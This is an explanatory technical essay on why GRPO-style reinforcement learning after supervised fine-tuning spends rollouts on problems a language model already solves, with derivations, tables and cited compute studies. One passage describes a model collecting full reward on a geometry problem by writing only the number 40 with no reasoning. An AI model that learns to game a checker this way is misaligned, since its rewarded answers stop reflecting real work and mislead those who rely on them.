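# Why supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can waste effort on what a model already does well

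## What do the two training stages do, and where is the waste said to lie?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting network contains a good deal of knowledge but answers questions poorly. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a network prompted with a question about the capital of France continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, which usually has two main stages for models meant to reason, write code or operate software. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring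 answers more likely. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) calls this sequence a "robust and widely-adopted industry standard".

Some researchers suspect that much of the effort in reinforcement learning goes to problems the model could already solve after supervised fine-tuning. How much of that effort is wasted depends on how each stage changes the model.

### The policy, and what each stage does to it

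At every step, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. This rule for choosing the next token is the model's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) relate this to older reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through an environment. The text so far corresponds to the state, and the next token to the action. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

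Both stages adjust $\theta$. SFT does so by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer that somebody supplied, and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. The penalty on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99. Every token of the example answer therefore carries its own correction. The tokens of the prompt usually carry none, since the aim is to teach the model to answer and not to predict what users will ask.

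RL maximises something that looks simpler:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $y$ comes from the model itself, and $r$ is a reward for the finished answer. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly say that supervised fine-tuning learns from annotated examples, while reinforcement learning learns from the model's own generations. On tasks with checkable answers, a simple program can compute the reward. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer may run to thousands of tokens, but this single number doesn't show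 where a wrong one went wrong.

### One training step on one problem

Most of the debate about waste concerns one RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). RL updates a model by comparing the reward for each attempt at a problem with a baseline. Older methods trained a second network to predict that baseline, while GRPO has the model attempt the problem several times and uses the average reward.

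Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the model gets eight attempts.

1. The model writes eight complete answers, sampling each token from its current policy. One such answer is a rollout. Some rollouts compute 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, others 20 × 24 − 3 × 24, and two of the eight slip in the arithmetic.
2. A program compares each final number with 408. Six rollouts receive reward 1 and two receive 0.
3. The average reward of the group is 0.75, and the standard deviation is 0.433.
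4. Each rollout gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. This comes to +0.58 for each correct rollout and −1.73 for each wrong one.
5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the six correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the two wrong ones, with the advantage as the weight.

Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so training makes a good line of working in a wrong answer less likely, along with the mistake. Two restraints keep each update small. The method stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, typically about 20% according to *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026). Many versions also penalize drift from a reference copy of the model. Each training step covers many problems at once. DeepSeek-R1's first RL stage used 32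 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, and DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question.

Now suppose all eight rollouts end on 408. Every reward is 1, so the average is also 1 and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero.) The model has generated eight answers and the program has checked them, but the rewards contribute nothing to the weight update. This is called an uninformative group, and eight wrong answers also produce one.

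### How well does the model know the problem?

The success rate, $p$, is the probability that the current model's rollout on a given problem is correct. Six correct rollouts out of eight suggest a rate of about 0.75, but eight is a small sample, and a model with a true rate of 0.9 would score exactly six about 15% of the time. The success rate also changes as training updates the weights, so a problem's difficulty depends on the model and how far it has been trained.

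A mastered problem is one whose success rate is close to 1, though the exact cutoff is a matter of choice. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, call such problems "saturated" and set the cutoff at more than 120 correct rollouts out of 128. They chose it because they train with 16 rollouts per problem, and 15/16 (which is 120/128) is the highest success rate at which one would expect at least one failure in each group of 16.

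Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For a single problem with success rate $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. The success rate measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@k with a large $k$ measures whether it can solve the problem at all. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), for instance, counts a problem as unsolved only if 256 samples contain no correct answer. Averaged over a set of problems, the two measures can move in opposite directions. If two problems start with a success rate of 0.5 each and training moves one to 1 and the other to 0.1, the average success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but average pass@8 falls from almost 1 to 0.78.

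Headroom is the gap between the best reward the model reaches in a few attempts and its average reward. Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, compute it from eight rollouts per prompt and then average over prompts:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{i\le 8} R(\tau_i) - \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} R(\tau_i)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a prompt and $R(\tau_i)$ is the reward of the $i$-th rollout. In the multiplication example the best reward is 1 and the average 0.75, so the headroom is 0.25. When rewards are only ever 0 or 1, the expected headroom on a problem is simply pass@8 minus the success rate.

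| Success rate on 17 × 24 | Pass@8 | Expected headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | almost 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.01 |

Headroom is close to zero at the top of the table because the model never reaches the good reward, and at the bottom because it nearly always does. You therefore can't tell from a low figure alone whether the model has mastered a problem or has no hope of solving it. Unlike the success rate, headroom also works for graded rewards. If a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 for clarity as well as correctness, eight correct answers can still get different scores, which RL can use to train the model.

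Entropy measures how varied the model's next-token choices are. At a single step it is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this over the tokens of each response, and over responses, to get the entropy of the policy as a whole. If the model opens its working on 17 × 24 by splitting the 24 half the time and rounding up the 17 the other half, the entropy at that choice is 0.69. If it splits the 24 in 99 cases out of 100, the entropy is 0.06 and the rollouts will look much alike. Entropy and success rate are different things. A model can be right every time by two different routes, or make the same mistake every time with great confidence. What low entropy does remove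 is exploration, since RL can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

A model fresh from next-token prediction may be able to multiply 17 × 24 but fail to put the final number where the checking program looks for it. If only one rollout in a thousand earns the reward, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts will contain only zeros. If a short course of SFT raises the success rate to one in five, about 83% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers.

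This is the usual reason for running SFT before RL. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls SFT a "format warm start" because the base model did not reliably produce the tags that separate its reasoning from its answer, which made the reward ambiguous. Kolekar and colleagues, who train agents to analyse advertising data through long sequences of software calls, say RL fails there without SFT for the same reason, because the advantages hold little usable signal when nearly every rollout fails.

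Verma also justifies running SFT before RL on cost, calling the order "economics, not dogma". SFT is cheap and stable, and it corrects the model on every token. In RL, the model has to generate whole answers before it can learn from them, and training runs break easily. It therefore makes sense to do as much as possible with SFT and save RL for what only it can do.

A famous exception is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would explore. This worked, partly because the starting model already averaged 15.6% on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and for DeepSeek-R1 the company went back to starting with SFT, on a few thousand examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RL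 without SFT first is unstable and produces degenerate output. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how well R1-Zero did.

Developers sometimes repeat the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes newer recipes that start with a general round of SFT, then train separate specialist models with more SFT and extensive RL, and finally merge them into one model. Within each branch, though, SFT still tends to come before RL.

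SFT raises success rates from zero, where all eight rewards are identical because all are 0. But it can also raise the success rate on some problems to nearly 1, where the rewards are identical again, and the worry about waste starts with these problems.

### Three claims about mastered problems

The argument consists of three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

Problems a model has already mastered give little training signal. In GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, if all eight answers in a group are correct, their advantages are all zero and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from. A model with a success rate of 0.97 still gets some signal, because an occasional wrong rollout produces an update.

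Standard GRPO samples the same number of rollouts for every problem, including those the model has already mastered, and it must generate them before anyone can know whether the rewards will differ. Verma calls this sampling by far the slowest part of the training loop. According to *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the fixed number of rollouts wastes compute on groups that are all correct or all wrong. An easy problem may well take fewer tokens, though, if the model answers it briefly.

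Training on mastered problems can do harm. Kolekar and colleagues warn that RL applied uniformly "can perturb already-calibrated skills". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) links a higher starting level in a skill to a greater risk of decline, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) associates training on easy problems with a fall in pass@k. This looks inconsistent with the claim about signal, since it is unclear what causes the damage if the advantages are zero.

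Old skills could erode during RL in two ways. The first is through occasional groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts. With seven correct rollouts and one wrong one, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, so the update pushes hard against the single failure and adds a little weight to the answers the model already favours. Enough such updates could narrow the policy. The second is through training on other problems. All problems share one set of weights, so an update from a hard geometry problem can change how the model multiplies. Dropping mastered problems from the training set would not prevent this second kind of harm and might make it worse. Evidence that old skills erode during RL therefore does not yet show that practising them is the cause.

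If the claims about signal and compute are right but the claim about harm is wrong, practising mastered problems wastes compute but does no harm, and a developer with compute to spare could ignore the waste.

These claims are narrower than the claim that the two-stage pipeline as a whole is wasteful. *SRFT* (2025) defends a version of that broader claim, arguing that a single stage which optimises both objectives together trains more efficiently than SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defends the two-stage sequence against other methods that mix SFT and RL. The two papers disagree about how to combine imitation with trial and error on all problems, including those the model usually gets wrong. Verma's complaint that budgets are wasted on using RL to teach what SFT could have taught is also separate, because it concerns things the model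 has yet to learn. Someone could accept all three claims about mastered problems and still think RL is the most valuable part of post-training, as long as the model has yet to master enough of the training problems.

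## Why does reinforcement learning learn so little from a problem the model already solves?

A nearly mastered problem still produces an occasional failure, and a short derivation shows how much the model can learn from it.

### The gradient of the success rate

Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises some quantity fastest. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a problem $x$ is the model's success rate $p$, the sum of the probabilities of all the correct answers. The gradient of the log-probability of a single answer $y$, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is called the score function, and moving the weights a small step along it makes that answer more likely. Let $g_+$ be the average score function over the model's correct answers and $g_-$ the average over its wrong ones.

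The gradient of a probability equals the probability times its score function, so summing over the correct answers gives

$$\nabla_\theta p = p\,g_+ .$$

The probabilities of all answers, right and wrong, add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The gradient of that total is therefore zero:

$$p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0 .$$

Now split $p\,g_+$ into $(1-p)\,p\,g_+$ and $p\cdot p\,g_+$, and in the second part replace $p\,g_+$ with $-(1-p)\,g_-$. The result is

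$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,\big[g_+ - g_-\big].$$

As $p$ nears 1, the factor $1-p$ brings the whole expression toward zero. Any probability one answer gains has to come from other answers. When 99% of the model's answers are correct, making one correct answer more likely mostly takes probability from other correct answers, so $p$ barely changes.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, reach the same expression from the side of the algorithm. Suppose the advantage is just the reward minus the group's average. Each success then has weight $1-p$ and each failure weight $-p$, and since successes make up a share $p$ of the rollouts, $p(1-p)$ appears in front of both averages. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, works this way. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the update becomes

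$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big[g_+ - g_-\big].$$

When the success rate $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, $p(1-p)$ falls to 4% of its former value, while $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls only to 20%. Both reach zero at $p=1$.

The difference in brackets is limited in size, so it cannot fully make up for this. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that if no token's score function is longer than some number $B$ and no answer runs past $T$ tokens, the gradient is at most $2BT\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ long, a bound that approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. The difference in brackets still varies with the question and the model, so two problems with the same success rate can produce gradients of quite different sizes.

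### How often is a whole group correct?

These formulas describe an average over infinitely many rollouts. A real group has eight or sixteen, and on a problem the model has nearly mastered, it often contains no failures. The model samples its rollouts independently, so the chance that all $G$ of them are correct is $p^G$.

| Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | All correct, $G=8$ | All correct, $G=16$ | All correct, $G=64$ |
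|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.004 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Larger groups are more likely to include a failure, but they require more rollouts. Even with the 64 rollouts per question that DeepSeekMath used, more than half of the groups at a success rate of 0.99 would contain only successes, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

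Uninformative groups are common. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up about half of a batch that samples problems evenly, and that their share rises as the model improves. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to call software tools, and only about 20% of the prompts produced rewards that differed between rollouts. When every rollout on a prompt earned the top reward, the chance of the same result on the next pass through the data was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for longer conversations over most of training.

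### One failure among eight

On the rare occasion when a nearly mastered problem does produce a failure, the update is far from tiny. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes GRPO's two possible advantages as

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

With seven correct rollouts out of eight, the algorithm estimates $p$ as 7/8, which gives the advantages quoted earlier: +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the failure. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the seven successes together carry as much weight as the one failure.

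A bound from Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, makes it possible to compare this group with others. Each rollout pulls on the weights in proportion to its advantage. Suppose that the other ingredient in that pull, the gradient of how much likelier the answer has become since the model wrote it, never exceeds some length $M$. Then the whole update can be no longer than $M$ times the average size of the advantages. With rewards of +1 and −1, that average turns out to equal $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and so

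$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\| \le M\sigma .$$

The bound leaves out any penalty for drifting from the reference model. An evenly split group has $\sigma=1$, a group with one failure in eight has $\sigma=0.66$, and an all-correct group has $\sigma=0$. A group with one failure in eight can therefore move the weights up to two-thirds as far as an evenly split group can. With rewards of 1 and 0, every $\sigma$ is half as large, but the advantages are the same, so the comparison still holds.

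The bound is an upper limit, so it guarantees a small update when the rewards hardly differ, but not a large one when they differ widely, since the contributions of different rollouts may cancel. The paper calls the prompts with the widest spread of rewards the most informative, but this theorem doesn't establish that.

How much the model learns on average from a mastered problem depends on both the size and the frequency of these updates. At a success rate of 0.99, about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. Averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update, the weight on $g_+-g_-$ is 0.026, compared with 0.46 for a problem the model solves half the time. The ratio is about one-eighteenth, whereas the formula for infinitely many rollouts gives one-fifth. Dividing by the standard deviation helps less than it seems to, because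 it can't produce an update from an all-correct group, where every reward is the same.

The occasional updates point in the right direction on average. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, given a mixed group, the expected GRPO update is the ideal gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on $p$. But individual updates are noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses groups with a single success, where one side of the comparison comes from only one rollout, so averaging can't reduce its noise. The same algebra applies to groups with a single failure.

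A lone failure may be a less representative sample than a lone success. When Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, its internal states on wrong answers resembled one another far less than its internal states on correct ones. If that also holds for problems the model has mastered, one wrong answer is a poor guide to the next, and making it less likely may do little to prevent the others.

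### What GRPO maximises

The same results look different from the standpoint of what the algorithm is trying to achieve. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods all climb some increasing function of $p$ and differ only in which one. REINFORCE, the classic method that weights each answer by its raw reward, climbs $p$ itself. GRPO, with large groups and a negligible constant in the denominator, climbs

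$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad h'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

GRPO's updates shrink as the model masters a problem, even though the slope $h'(p)$ increases as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. By this measure, going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about four times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.51. But the update is $h'(p)$ times $\nabla_\theta p$, and $\nabla_\theta p$ shrinks like $p(1-p)$, which is faster than $h'(p)$ grows near $p = 1$.

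Okonkwo and colleagues turn this function into a map by placing each problem on a quarter circle at the angle $\psi=\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, with problems the model never solves at one end and problems it always solves at the other. Pairs of problems separated by equal distances along the arc are equally easy to tell apart by sampling. This isn't true of equal differences in $p$, since it takes many more rollouts to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51 than 0.98 from 0.99.

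On this arc, GRPO gives every problem the same weight except near the two ends, where the weight ramps down to zero because the answers in a group are increasingly likely to be all correct or all wrong. Each ramp is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ wide, where $G$ is the group size. The upper ramp starts at a success rate of roughly 0.88 for groups of eight, 0.94 for groups of sixteen and 0.98 for groups of 64, so the point at which a problem starts to count as mastered in training depends partly on the group size. Even where the weights are equal, the same general improvement in the model moves a problem less along the arc the closer it is to either end, which is the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ again.

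Davis and Recht observe that normalising by the variance instead of the standard deviation would bring the objective close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the log-odds is $g_+-g_-$, with no shrinking factor in front, so this change could in principle scale the small expected gradient back up. But a group still needs a wrong answer before there is anything to scale. With groups of eight at a success rate of 0.99, the average weight would be 0.08, because only 8% of groups would contain both outcomes. The scaling would also magnify the noise of single failures. The shortage of wrong answers near $p=1$ therefore remains the obstacle under any choice of weights.

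All these objectives reach their maximum when the model puts all the probability on correct answers, so the gradient should vanish at $p=1$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations* calls GRPO "a natural curriculum" because the gradient concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That is a fair description of the updates, but standard GRPO still spends compute on every problem, whether or not the model already solves it.

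### Training on problems with no spread at all

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model only on such problems. The researchers sampled 512 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for each competition problem in the MATH collection, and selected 190 problems on which all 512 attempts had the same outcome. They then ran GRPO on these problems with eight rollouts per problem and a light penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) for drifting from the reference model. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the update and training mainly kept the model where it was.

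This confirms the arithmetic, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about mastered problems. The 190 problems include both those the model always solved and those it never solved, so the experiment can't separate the two. The cut-off is also extreme, because a model that fails 0.6% of the time would get 512 correct answers in a row only about one time in twenty. The solved problems therefore very probably had success rates above 99%. On a problem with a 95% success rate, a third of groups would contain a failure, and the rewards would have a real effect on training.

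The KL penalty applies to every rollout regardless of its reward, so when it is switched on, a group of all-correct rollouts still has some effect on the weights. In a batch that also contains harder problems, the penalty tends to keep the model's behaviour on the problems it has mastered close to that of the reference model. Many recent versions of GRPO drop the penalty, so all-correct groups contribute nothing to the update.

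### Where the result came from

The general result is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient on an input vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward is small, for any reward within a fixed range. Their bound is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma\,\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3},$$

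where $V(x)$ is the expected reward on input $x$, $L$ is the length of the output and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. They proved a similar result for PPO, the method from which DeepSeek developed GRPO.

They were worried about the opposite case, inputs the model handles badly. Before fine-tuning, a model's likely answers to an input may all receive the same low reward, which gives RL no direction in which to improve. They found many such inputs in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. On NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus didn't help.

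Poor exploration could have explained those failures, so they also built small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly. RL was still very slow on inputs where rewards varied little. SFT learned those inputs quickly, because its gradient disappears only when the model already reproduces the example answers about as well as it can. On some datasets, SFT on just 1% of the inputs was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

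When Razin and colleagues measured how often small spread in reward was a problem, they left out inputs whose average reward was already above 0.9. In IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, most inputs with little spread already scored well, and neither SFT nor RL changed their scores much.

They also argued that an input with almost no gradient contributes little to an update even with Adam, the optimiser most developers use. Adam rescales gradients, so a small gradient need not mean a small step, but it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and that input's contribution stays negligible beside those of the others. This argument assumes that the batch contains inputs with larger gradients. If the model has mastered nearly every problem in the batch, rescaling could enlarge the small gradient that remains, including the noise from single failures.

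The first theorem did not rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink as well. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. This matters only indirectly for a mastered problem, because a problem with an expected reward of 0.99 has at most 0.01 left to gain. But including it lowers the average variance of a training set that also contains problems worth solving.

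### Unsolved problems and graded rewards

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ changes nothing in most of these formulas. A problem the model solves one time in a hundred gives the same factor $p(1-p)$ as one it solves 99 times in a hundred, and the same 92% chance that a group of eight is uninformative. Only the signs of the advantages change, so that a lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. But the model can still gain 0.99 of reward on the rarely solved problem and only 0.01 on the mastered one. Wasting rollouts on the rarely solved problem therefore means missing a large possible improvement, while on the mastered one it mostly wastes just the rollouts.

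Rare outcomes on very hard and very easy problems are also suspect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem on which the model wrote only the number 40, with no reasoning, and earned the full reward. Rewarding lucky guesses can teach a model to skip the reasoning. On a mastered problem, the checker may instead reject a correct answer, perhaps because the model wrote 18.00 where the answer key has 18. If the checker wrongly rejected one correct answer in a hundred, a perfectly mastered problem would appear to have a success rate of 0.99, and every mixed group it produced would penalise a correct solution with an advantage of about −2.65.

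Graded rewards affect how much a model can learn from a problem it already solves more than any normalisation does, because correct answers can still differ in score. Razin and colleagues' theorems cover graded rewards, since they assume only that the reward is bounded.

Standard GRPO, however, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which erases the scale of the differences. If seven answers score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.98, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, exactly as if the eighth answer had been wrong. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, they would be +0.0025 and −0.0175. With a graded reward, standard GRPO can therefore keep making full-sized updates on a problem the model has mastered. Whether the model learns anything from them depends on whether a gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality or just the judge's inconsistency.

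## What does exploration cost, and how much of it can be saved?

When all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, the rewards don't change the weights, but the model has still generated eight answers. How much compute this wastes depends on how much of a training step goes into generating answers and how often a group of rollouts is uninformative.

### The bill for one training step

An RL step has three parts. The model generates rollouts, a program or a second model scores them, and the optimiser updates the weights. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, add up the arithmetic in FLOPs, which are single operations on decimal numbers:

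$$F_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{fwd}}\,(N+R)\,T_{\text{rollout}} + c_{\text{bwd}}\,N f_{\text{eff}}\,T_{\text{update}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model under training, and $R$ is the number in the reward model, or zero if a simple program does the checking. $T_{\text{rollout}}$ counts the tokens the model generates, and $T_{\text{update}}$ counts the tokens it trains on. The factor $f_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 when training adjusts every weight and somewhat lower for methods that adjust only a small add-on. A common rule of thumb sets the two constants at 2 FLOPs per weight to run a token through the network and 6 to train on it, because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

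SFT trains on existing text, which takes $6N$ operations per token. RL must first generate the text, which takes another $2N$, for a total of $8N$. It also generates several answers per problem. With eight rollouts, each as long as the example answer used in SFT, RL takes nearly eleven times as many operations on that problem as SFT.

By this count, generation takes about a quarter of the compute in an RL step. Wilhelm and Kao trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with two rollouts per problem, and in their best runs with rule-based rewards, updates took about 72% of the compute. This share may simply follow from the accounting, though they treat it as something a developer can tune. With the rule-of-thumb constants and their $f_{\text{eff}}$ of about 0.85, any run that trains once on every token it generates spends $5.1/(5.1+2)$, or 72%, of its compute on updates.

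Generation takes far more time than any other part of an RL step. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO steps of 128 problems with eight rollouts each. A step took 121.85 seconds, of which the rollout phase took 103.75, or 85%. Computing the rewards took 0.4 seconds. Generation is slow because the model must finish each token before it can start the next, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. If most of the remaining 18 seconds went to the update, an SFT step on 128 example answers, with an eighth as many tokens, would take two or three seconds, and the RL step would take roughly fifty times as long.

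These proportions depend on the set-up. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use some GPUs (the chips that run the model) to generate answers while others update the weights. Generation then takes up chips more than it adds waiting time. Scoring can also require a lot of compute. If a reward model with 7 billion weights reads everything that a 3-billion-weight model writes, scoring takes more than twice as much compute as generation, according to the formula.

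The simplest way to save computation is to leave all-correct groups out of the update. This avoids three-quarters of the arithmetic for those groups, but by Zhao and colleagues' timings it saves at most 15% of the time they take, because the model has already generated them. As *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) points out, penalties such as the one for drifting from the reference model also stop applying to the omitted groups, so they no longer mildly discourage changes in the model's behaviour on problems it has mastered.

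### What does an informative group cost?

Suppose a system keeps drawing groups of $G$ rollouts on one problem until a group contains both right and wrong answers. The chance that any one group does so is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, so the expected number of rollouts is

$$\frac{G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates a related quantity, the expected number of rollouts if the model draws them one at a time and stops once it has both a success and a failure. The first rollout is correct with probability $p$, and the model then needs an average of $1/(1-p)$ more to produce a failure. It is wrong with probability $1-p$, and the model then needs an average of $1/p$ more to produce a success. Including the first rollout, the expected total is $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$.

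| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 20 | 64 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 29 | 66 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 108 | 135 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,004 | 1,008 | 1,032 | 1,000 |

When the model solves a problem half the time, the group size determines how many rollouts are needed. For a mastered problem it hardly matters, because every column approaches $1/(1-p)$, the average number of attempts it takes to see one failure. A better group size therefore can't remove the need for many rollouts on mastered problems. These figures are averages, and a high chance of seeing both a success and a failure takes more rollouts. By Li and colleagues' formula, a 90% chance at a success rate of 0.99 takes 229. When they sampled 256 answers to each of 1,000 problems from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, they found that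 the usual eight rollouts were enough only for success rates between about 0.1 and 0.9.

All this buys very little on a mastered problem, where the model has almost no reward left to gain.

### How many uninformative groups come from mastered problems?

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on the MATH collection with eight rollouts per problem. Of the 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced uninformative groups. These groups used more than 46 million tokens, or about 4,600 per step and 580 per answer, so each step probably consisted of a single group. The share of uninformative steps rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

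These numbers are not clear evidence of waste on mastered problems, because Yu and colleagues don't separate all-correct groups from all-wrong ones or name the model whose logs they used. The rise is consistent with growing mastery, since an improving model should produce fewer all-wrong groups over time. It is also consistent with the model's answers becoming less varied, which would produce more uniform groups of both kinds.

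Li and colleagues separate the waste from all-wrong groups from the waste from all-correct groups, for a run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,917 mathematics problems. In the first 70 steps, about one pass through the data, nearly all the waste came from all-wrong groups, which peaked at around 95% of all groups. After about 600 steps the all-correct share climbed, eventually to about 40%, while the all-wrong share stayed around 20%. By step 1,000 only about 20% of rollouts contributed to the update. These late-phase figures are approximate readings from different points, so they don't add up to 100%. At the end of the run, the model always solved 8,676 of the problems (48%) and never solved 3,793 (21%).

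So mastered problems caused almost none of the waste at the start of this run and about two-thirds of it by the end. But the run began from a pretrained model, without a separate round of SFT. SFT would probably have shortened the phase in which nearly every answer was wrong, so a run that starts after SFT may resemble the later part of Li and colleagues' run from the start. If so, mastered problems would make up a larger share of the waste over the whole run, though the share would still depend on how hard the problems are for the model.

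We can say only that some unknown part of Yu and colleagues' 58.77% concerns mastery. We can't safely apply the two-thirds figure to it, because MATH is a different set of problems and the model may have been a different size.

### Discarding groups after generation

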